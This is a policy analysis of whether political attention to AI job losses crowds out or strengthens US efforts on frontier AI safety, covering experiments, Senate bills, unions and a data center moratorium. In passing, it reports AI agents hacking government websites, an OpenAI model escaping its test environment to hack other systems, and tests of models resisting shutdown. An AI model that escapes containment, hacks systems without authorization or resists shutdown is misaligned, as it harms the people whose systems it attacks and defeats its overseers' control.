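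The Senate could set up a select committee by itself. A joint committee would need the House to agree, but it could keep the two chambers from learning the subject separately and writing bills that don't match. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unusually strong because it could send legislation to both chambers. Critics came to see it as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Select and joint committees don't always have the power to write bills, so members who care about loss of control should probably worry more about securing that power than about which type of committee to create.

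Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a party still debating how to set up guardrails quickly. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) objected that Schumer, as majority leader in 2023, had held much of the Senate's work on AI in private, and they wanted public hearings this time. Private meetings can help negotiators compromise, but they also let whoever picks the guests choose which risks senators hear about.

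Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia are joining Moran to start the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on safety and security risks from advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus is a voluntary group that can't approve bills. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will do much, because technology companies fund its members and help write the rules.

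By December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) was reporting on Democrats' plans amid unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models and fears that AI could escape human control. The election gave these Democrats the committee chairs, including the one Cruz has held, but not enough votes to act alone. Hickenlooper expected at most 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, so a bill would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Senate Republicans and two-thirds of the House.

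## Whether attention to jobs crowds out loss of control and security

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its committees will decide how much time each AI risk gets. According to the crowding-out argument, the more time they spend on layoffs, the less they will do about security and loss of control. The argument assumes that attention is limited, that AI risks compete for the same share of it, and that legislators give that share to whichever AI risk worries the most voters. If all of this is true, a campaign about jobs makes tests on frontier models less likely.

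More hearings on one AI risk don't have to mean fewer on another. A committee's time is limited, but it can take time from subjects other than AI. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings a year on AI, 3 of them on loss of control. Layoffs then fill the news, and the committee doubles its AI hearings to 20 by holding fewer on postal reform. If 4 of the 20 are on loss of control, its share falls from 30 to 20 percent, but it gets one more hearing than before. This wouldn't prove that the layoffs helped, because without them, better AI systems might have led to 6 hearings on loss of control.

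The claim that legislators act on the most popular worry is weaker. Jobs may well be that worry, since concern about job loss drew 78 percent agreement in a survey by the polling firm Verasight, the strongest and most consistent result across groups of voters. But federal documents mention the security of AI systems about nine times as often as jobs, and states have passed far more laws on deepfakes than on layoffs.

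*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critically examines the better-known reverse argument, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harm AI already does. For each supposed effect of such talk, it examines whether the effect occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms. The same questions are useful for judging whether attention to jobs crowds out other risks. Candidates may talk constantly about layoffs while Congress neglects loss of control, but industry lobbying may be the cause of that neglect.

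Attention to jobs could crowd out loss of control and security among voters, on committee calendars or within a single bill. Researchers have run experiments only on voters, and most of these tested whether attention to loss of control and security crowds out attention to jobs, rather than the reverse.

### A finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she warned that efforts to raise concern about global warming could lower concern about other risks. The 2008 recession seemed to support the hypothesis, since people then expressed more doubt that climate change was real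 or serious.

COVID-19 was a tougher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But people talked about climate change much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of British tweets in the year up to February 2020 and in 0.064 percent over the next six months.

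Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. An early version of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reported that people who grew more worried about the virus also tended to grow more worried about the climate, a pattern psychologists call affect generalization. The evidence for it is mixed, according to *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*.

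These results are less reassuring for legislation than they first appear. In Bromley-Trujillo and Poe's study of state climate laws, public attention predicted new policies much better than public worry did, and COVID-19 reduced that attention. People may also stop worrying about a risk they have ignored for long enough. Research described by CU Boulder (2020) found that briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing.

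Attention can come back, though. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans shared 80 percent less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered temporarily that autumn, during record wildfires. A dramatic incident may similarly bring attention back to a neglected AI risk, as the hacks by AI agents seem to have done in the Senate in September 2026.

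AI layoffs and loss of control are also more closely connected than COVID-19 and climate change. In the early data from Sisco and colleagues, days with more tweets about COVID-19 had fewer about terrorism but more about unemployment, which the pandemic was causing. AI that can do a job without supervision threatens whoever holds that job and may also be harder to control, so news about one danger could easily lead to discussion of the other. But a long news story about a laid-off translator can also leave out loss of control entirely.

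### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on AI itself in three online experiments. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines for each group would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

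The existential headlines did make catastrophe seem more plausible. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If such talk were a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
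| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

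Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a drop as large as the one in May, at least among Americans. The May sample was half British, so the effect may differ between the two countries.

Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, so the experiments tested worry much more than attention. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing a year of campaign advertising. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how institutions divide money, expertise and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded fairly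 modestly that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

The research impressed Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once believed the distraction argument. He used the occasion to admit that he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that campaigners on bias and campaigners on catastrophic risk had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, despite being mostly unwilling to work together.

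### Experiments that start from job loss

A finding that talk of catastrophe doesn't reduce worry about jobs leaves open whether talk of jobs reduces worry about catastrophe. Fear of losing work is common and concrete, and five headlines about rogue AI are unlikely to reduce it. Fear of losing control of AI is vaguer for most people and might weaken more easily.

Hoes and Gilardi's public data allow a partial check, because one group read headlines about immediate harms and the researchers also asked about existential risks. But those headlines covered subjects such as discrimination and misinformation, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about jobs. In a proper test, researchers would have people read about job losses and then ask them whether they support rules on frontier AI. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this, though several come close.

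In the largest study, from late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but the effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later. The statement also did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition.

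None of the nine policies in the survey was specific to frontier AI. The closest was stronger regulation of AI and social media, and others included the minimum wage and a tax on robots. Support for constraints on big technology companies rose slightly after every version of the statement, including one that praised AI, so fear for jobs probably wasn't the reason.

Battiston and colleagues could still test for crowding out with the answers they already have. Participants wrote two arguments for or against intervention, and a language model sorted these into eight categories, including job losses and security risks. The pessimistic statement raised mentions of job losses by 12.1 points. Because participants could give only two arguments, some may have left out security to mention jobs. The main analysis merges the eight categories into four, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

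Other experiments suggest that people's views on AI and jobs are hard to change. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about how technology would affect different kinds of work. Support for regulating AI changed only modestly on average, but a lot among people who knew more about technology. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told participants that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. A jobs campaign that barely changes how worried voters are can't displace much of their worry about anything else, although it could still change what legislators talk about.

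In *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement*, Scartascini (2025) surveyed 4,147 people in four Latin American countries and showed some of them a warning that AI could eliminate up to 60 percent of jobs. Participants could then choose only among labor policies, such as making companies keep their workers, so their answers don't measure views on AI safety.

Two more recent experiments do include questions about AI regulation, but their registry entries list no results. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to inform people in poorer countries about job disruption, bias, privacy or international competition. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people a video on economics, with one version explaining how technology can replace workers. Regulation covers many policies, though,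 and someone who wants limits on hiring software may have no opinion about tests for frontier models.

In the summer of 2026, the messaging firm Engagious had focus groups of liberals and conservatives listen to scripts that began with current problems, including jobs, and moved on to catastrophic risks (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July, the second half relied on warnings from AI executives, and conservatives did not find it convincing. In August, it instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, which persuaded far more people. Hearing about jobs first evidently didn't stop them from worrying about loss of control. But no group heard about catastrophic risks alone, so the opening may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

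### Existential risk and its rivals in 2023

Existential risk from AI drew new attention in the spring of 2023. An open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Critics objected that this attention would hurt work on existing harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, warned that it would divert resources and legislative attention.

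Late that year, an analysis on an online forum found few signs of such a shift. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Advocates who focused on current harms gained social media followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, or about $440,000 a year, compared with about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant.

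The analysis also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 harms, advocates and organizations associated with the other side of the argument. For ten of them, the estimate was too close to zero to show whether interest rose or fell. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, seemed to rise, while interest in copyright and in "AI ethics" seemed to fall. The drop for copyright was fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk.

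Some evidence suggests that attention to existential risk crowded out jobs instead. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers had explained beforehand that other forums were better suited to bias and job losses. That explanation is reasonable, but organizers would also give it if existential risk were crowding out those subjects.

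This evidence is weak. The analysis covered only a few months, and a foundation may settle a grant long before announcing it. The search estimates are valid only if no hidden factor affected interest in both subjects, which is hard to believe because AI was constantly in the news that year. The author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the existential-risk side. The findings also may not apply to a jobs campaign, because in 2023 the worry competing with familiar ones was new and strange, while jobs are a familiar worry.

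People who worry about existential risk often argue more broadly that fears about AI usually reinforce each other. In their view, people who learn of a new danger from a technology seldom become less afraid of the old ones, and most measures against everyday harms don't get in the way of measures against catastrophe. But they allow for exceptions in politics. If a senator lists five dangers, an opponent can attack the least plausible and ignore the other four. Some also complain that the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated the word with campaigns about bias.

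This argument is close to what the experiments found about people's fears, but it is less convincing about legislators, who can satisfy a general demand to "do something about AI" with whichever bill is easiest to pass. The complaint about the word "safety" also suggests that attention to jobs could hurt safety bills even if Congress had unlimited time, because conservatives might come to associate tests on frontier models with robot taxes and union demands.

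### Committee calendars

Nobody seems to have tested whether hearings on jobs crowd out hearings on AI safety. Researchers could use hearing records to check whether committees that handle both issues held fewer safety hearings after a burst of news about layoffs. Committees that handle only safety would serve as a comparison, since news about layoffs should affect their schedules less.

For now, AI bills on jobs mostly don't compete with bills on loss of control and security for the same Senate committee's time. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner's jobs bill, S. 3108, went to the labor committee, while Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI, S. 2938, went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

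The separation doesn't extend to floor votes or senators' staff. A senator with one technology aide has to decide which bill the aide reads first.

### Who sponsors both kinds of bill

If work on jobs displaced work on frontier AI in individual offices, we might expect different senators to sponsor the two bills. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists five names between them:

| Senator | Jobs bill (S. 3108) | Frontier AI bill (S. 2938) |
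|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, R-Missouri | Lead sponsor, November 5, 2025 | Lead sponsor, September 29, 2025 |
| Marsha Blackburn, R-Tennessee | Joined March 19, 2026 | Joined March 19, 2026 |
| Mark Warner, D-Virginia | Joined November 5, 2025 | – |
| Tim Kaine, D-Virginia | Joined January 29, 2026 | – |
| Richard Blumenthal, D-Connecticut | – | Joined September 29, 2025 |

Two of the five senators, Hawley and Blackburn, are on both bills. Hawley wrote both, and Blackburn may have agreed to support a colleague's two AI bills on the same day. Because senators don't sign bills at random, the overlap is less significant than a comparison with chance suggests. If four senators chosen at random had signed one bill and three the other, the expected overlap would be 4 × 3 / 100, or 0.12 senators.

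The overlap does show that a senator can lead on both subjects. Hawley introduced the frontier AI bill 37 days before the jobs bill and was still asking for a vote on it ten months after the jobs bill, so the jobs bill didn't replace it. Bernie Sanders, who isn't on either bill, has also taken up both subjects. His staff produced the estimate of 97 million lost jobs, and a year later he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

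A list of sponsors can't show how much more these senators would have done about frontier AI if nobody had worried about jobs. It also leaves out the members who matter most for the crowding-out argument, those who had no interest in AI until layoffs became a campaign issue. A better test would follow these members through the next Congress and check whether they are more or less likely to sponsor bills on loss of control than similar members who never took up the jobs issue.

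Cosponsoring also takes little effort and doesn't get a bill passed. Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs a subcommittee. For that reason, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested in March that the bill might now have enough influence behind it to be considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

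The jobs bill would also burden companies far less than S. 2938. It would require quarterly figures and has no penalties, while S. 2938 would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system that didn't comply with its testing program and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A senator can therefore support the jobs bill and tell voters about having acted on AI without backing heavy requirements for companies. Warner and Kaine may have had other reasons for signing only the jobs bill, such as preferring a different approach to frontier AI.

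### Room within a single bill

Jobs and frontier AI can also compete for space in the same bill, because each added subject may bring in another committee and another set of opponents. In the FRONTIER Act, the clearest federal case, jobs lost out to frontier AI. Connecticut's legislature, however, covered both subjects in one law.

S. 2938 also covers both employment and loss of control. Senators can easily list several risks in one bill, but the Energy Department would have to decide how to divide its work among them. If it had 20 researchers and assigned 8 to study effects on employment, 12 would be left to test whether models resist shutdown.

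Researchers have not tested whether this kind of competition is common, but they could start with the federal documents that Hung and colleagues scored. Of the 684 documents, 36 mention inequality and job quality and 38 mention AI pursuing its own goals. If the two subjects were unrelated, about two documents (36 × 38 / 684) would mention both. A much higher number would suggest that the subjects tend to appear together, and zero would be weak evidence of crowding out. The comparison would have to allow for document length, because a 500-page defense bill is likely to mention almost every risk on the list.

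## Whether worries about jobs can build support for AI safety law

Groups that want safety rules for frontier AI have money and draft legislation but few voters behind them. The unions in the AFL-CIO represent nearly 15 million workers, and most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some safety advocates therefore want to ally with people who fear layoffs. Others think such an alliance would produce popular but badly designed laws, or none.

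### The case for starting with jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

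Messages about jobs had the best average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

This method stops people from rating everything highly, but it produces only relative scores. Every question yields one "most" and one "least", so some messages will score low even if all of them are persuasive. A message about existential risk could rank last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than phoning a legislator. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

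Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws against everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic risks. Their main example is public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help against a model that escapes control. They acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

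The example is about children and doesn't carry over well to jobs. A safety test could catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because that is a fault in the product, but it would find nothing wrong with a model that replaces an accountant, because that model is working as intended. Concern about children therefore seems more likely than concern about jobs to lead to rules on testing, though jobs may attract more attention.

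### A plan to use unrest over automation

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), University of Oslo researchers Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about job losses to win an international ban on advanced AI research. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents for the same purpose, but Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and that a large one may come too late. They argue that mass unemployment is harder to explain away, that unions can organize across borders, and that small businesses threatened by AI might join the unions.

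The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that safety advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections or a basic income. They write that workers "need to feel the pain". One part of the safety community would provoke the backlash while another part organized the workers.

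Unions would be unlikely to welcome allies who wanted their members to lose their jobs faster. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan could defeat itself if people found out about it, and publishing it in a journal makes that more likely. They also admit that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI.

Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before companies have automated enough work to cause a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need to see profits, so useful products should come before the most dangerous models. The events of 2026 fit the objection better, because AI agents hacked government websites while researchers still had no reliable way to tell which layoffs AI had caused. But none of those hacks threatened humanity's survival, so they don't show which side is right.

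### Leicht's case against

Anton Leicht thinks safety advocates should usually avoid making their issue more salient. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a big political issue, policy follows the national mood more than the merits. Suppose a recession doubles unemployment in 2028. Voters would blame AI even if it had little to do with the recession, and Congress might pass a harsh law. If the economy then recovered, interest could fade just as more dangerous models arrived.

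Politicians also tend to fit a new issue into arguments they already make. Bernie Sanders has spent decades attacking corporations, so he treats AI as another case of corporate power. When AI is framed this way, a proposal's success depends on what voters think of democratic socialism, and hardly at all on whether it would make models safer.

Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, need public pressure, and that a slightly wrong tax can still do some good. He thinks frontier safety is different because a slightly wrong law can be worse than none. For example, many people who want to pause AI development want an international treaty, since a purely American pause could move the work abroad. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht predicts that a coalition facing an election would pass the American pause, celebrate, and leave the treaty for later.

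Safety advocates would also have little power inside such a coalition. Groups concerned with jobs or the environment have more members and bigger lobbies, so their demands would survive the bargaining. Moderate politicians who borrowed the coalition's message would probably keep the language about jobs and drop the warnings about catastrophe.

Leicht's last argument is that it is easier to agree on stopping a bill than on writing one. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 members can block a bill for 41 different reasons, but 60 have to accept the same text to advance one. He would rather have specialists from industry and the safety side work out compromises while few voters are watching. It bothers him that this delays the public's say, but he thinks elected representatives should get a chance to try something first, and voters can then judge the result.

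### If the companies won't compromise

The strongest reply is that safety advocates can succeed in private only if AI companies are willing to cooperate. If the companies spend heavily to prevent regulation instead, public pressure is the only option advocates have left. Leicht accepts that turning to it is then rational, and he warns the industry that refusing to compromise now makes much worse regulation more likely later.

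The record partly supports each side. California and New York passed their frontier safety laws without a mass movement, but both laws are fairly modest. Specialists produced the FRONTIER Act, but Congress did not pass it. The industry-funded network Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's law. That gave advocates reason to doubt that moderation would be rewarded.

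*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies differently, arguing that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. It adds that Leicht's fear requires safety advocates to have an odd amount of influence, enough to make a pause popular but too little to affect its details.

Leicht agreed that the movement would come either way. He answered that this amount of influence is quite plausible, because helping to spread a slogan is easier than getting a coalition to accept a burdensome treaty. He was mainly worried that the movement would damage the case for AI safety. His point about coalitions seems right for treaties, which offer little to someone worried about a power bill. It is less convincing for simpler demands, such as independent audits, which a labor or consumer group can accept while giving up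 almost nothing.

### How a broad coalition kept state AI laws alive

In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Senator Ted Cruz championed it.

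The opposition was unusually broad. Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups, along with faith leaders and conservative governors. The AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions, including unions of actors, musicians and teachers, wrote to senators in June and ended their letter by listing worker surveillance, firing by algorithm, manipulation of prices and wages, deepfakes and dangerous experiments with automation. NewsGuild-CWA (2025), a union of journalists, stressed that it did not oppose AI and had negotiated more than three dozen contracts covering its use. Leicht remembers opponents ranging from artists in Nashville to people warning of doom on Steve Bannon's podcast.

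Cruz then tried to split the ban's opponents by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and protect certain laws. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, the new text had language on child safety and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. The deal would have given child safety groups and musicians much of what they wanted, but it included no comparable exception for unions or AI safety groups.

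On June 30 the AFL-CIO (2025) urged senators to remove the whole provision, calling the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version". Blackburn withdrew her support, citing problems with the wording, and the deal collapsed. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the ban from the bill.

The coalition was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He had an interest in saying so, but the outcome could plausibly have depended on one senator. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had little reason to defend the ban in a recorded vote.

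Labor's contribution is also hard to isolate. In Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*, the creative industries claimed the result as their own win. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) called it a victory for children and families. Cruz's list of the people who had "hated the moratorium" included a teachers' union leader, but also China. Governors and attorneys general would have defended their states' powers without help from unions.

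Still, the vote mattered for frontier AI, because California enacted SB 53 three months later and a ban could have prevented the state from enforcing it. Unions that were trying to protect workers from surveillance also helped preserve the states' power to regulate catastrophic risks, without having to agree on how states should use it.

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In July 2025, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition told Trump that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". When Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn, the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for AI safety rules, posted a further labor letter, dated December 3, on its website. This is some of the clearest evidence of labor and safety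 groups working together. That month Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which the coalition could not block by lobbying Congress because the order did not need a vote there. A year later Congress still had not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

### What the data center moratorium would do

The moratorium bill was a harder test for the same kind of alliance, because its supporters had to agree on what they wanted. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions.

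Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with ten warnings about AI, mostly in the words of executives. Six are about jobs. Only one, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, gives odds of extinction. A second list, of people who have called for regulation or a pause, is mostly about safety.

| Harm | Evidence cited in the bill | What Congress would have to ensure |
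|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Six of the ten warnings | Policies to prevent displacement |
| Extinction or loss of control | Hinton's estimate, two open letters | Federal approval of AI products before release |
| Concentrated wealth | The fortunes of five billionaires | AI companies share their wealth with the public |
| Surveillance | A prediction by Larry Ellison of Oracle | Approval process protects privacy and civil rights |
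| Power bills and environmental damage | A Louisiana data center using three times as much electricity as New Orleans | No higher bills, no harm to the environment |

The bill would also require new data centers to get local approval, provide union construction jobs and take no subsidies. It would ban exports of AI chips and computers to countries without comparable laws.

Under the safety condition, federal officials would approve products before release, but a company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without releasing it. Some of the loss-of-control incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models. Companies could also keep training on their existing data centers.

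### Who supported it

The moratorium had little support in Congress. The House bill had nine cosponsors in June, according to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Leicht reports that moderate Democrats, including Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the idea within hours of its announcement in March. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about pausing data centers (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna expressed support, and Khanna wanted a pause just in certain states.

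Data center pauses did better at the state level. Axios reported that New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers and that candidates of both parties supported pauses in their own states. These measures mostly reflect anger about electricity and land, so they provide little evidence about support for AI safety.

Unions were divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) and union leaders' own statements:

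| Organization | Position on the federal moratorium |
|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed it |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorsed it |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown, no formal endorsement |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support it, wants safeguards |
| AFL-CIO | Wants guardrails, not a moratorium |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against construction bans |

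Fear for jobs doesn't give unions a common position on AI. Nurses fear that hospitals will use AI to replace their judgment, while electricians get work from new data centers. The building trades federation, which has more than 3 million members, has formed partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft. A pause that protects accountants' jobs next year could eliminate electricians' jobs now.

The alliance between Sanders and union leaders was far weaker than it looked at an event in April. About half a dozen union leaders stood beside him, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, said afterward, "We did not call for the moratorium."

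### Would it reduce the risks?

Nat Purser, then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argued in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that it would not. Data centers need land, power, cooling and chips, and many countries can supply most of these. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, companies built in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia instead. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but other countries would have to copy American labor and environmental priorities to buy chips. Purser thought the ban would waste leverage that the United States could use for a safety agreement. The definition of an AI data center also covers some that mainly run ordinary online services.

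Some people who want a halt to superintelligence were skeptical too. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* favors a treaty with international monitoring of computing power. It warns that a moratorium could set back the political movement needed to get that treaty, because the public associates data centers with water and electricity.

These criticisms of what the bill would do if it passed are convincing, but it had almost no chance of passing, and its main effect was on the debate. A reader of Purser's article suggested that the bill could introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to other AI risks by taking their concerns seriously. That may have happened, but nobody seems to have measured it.

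A small change in how the sponsors described the bill gives some support to Leicht's prediction. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, said AI must not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". In June, Ocasio-Cortez's office replaced the last item with "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" in the June announcement, so the change may be only an editor's choice.

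### A letter to the Senate without unions

After the summer's incidents with AI agents, 20 organizations and five individuals, including Bores, sent Senate leaders a letter on September 16, 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The organizations included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, the children's group Common Sense Media, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

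No union or artists' organization signed. The signers asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They listed whistleblowers and children's use of chatbots as other subjects that deserved attention, but did not mention jobs, wages or workers.

The organizers may not have invited unions, or may have wanted a short letter that senators could act on quickly. Either way, unions had little to gain from signing, because only the last of the three requests, on state laws, matched something the AFL-CIO had campaigned for. The letter shows that safety groups can build a fairly broad coalition without labor, but that coalition evidently wasn't enough, as the Senate talks stalled within two weeks.

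### What unions want from AI law

The AFL-CIO's demands are mostly about the workplace. At its convention in June 2026, speakers attacked surveillance pricing, software that monitors workers, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Delegates adopted a resolution that data centers should use union labor and technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for protection of intellectual property and disclosure of AI in hiring. Coverage of the convention mentions no demand for testing frontier models or reporting loss of control.

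Liz Shuler, the federation's president, has used language that a safety group could endorse. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), she called a race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". But "guardrails" can mean limits on using software to fire workers or tests for whether a model resists shutdown, and Shuler's federation has campaigned for the first of these.

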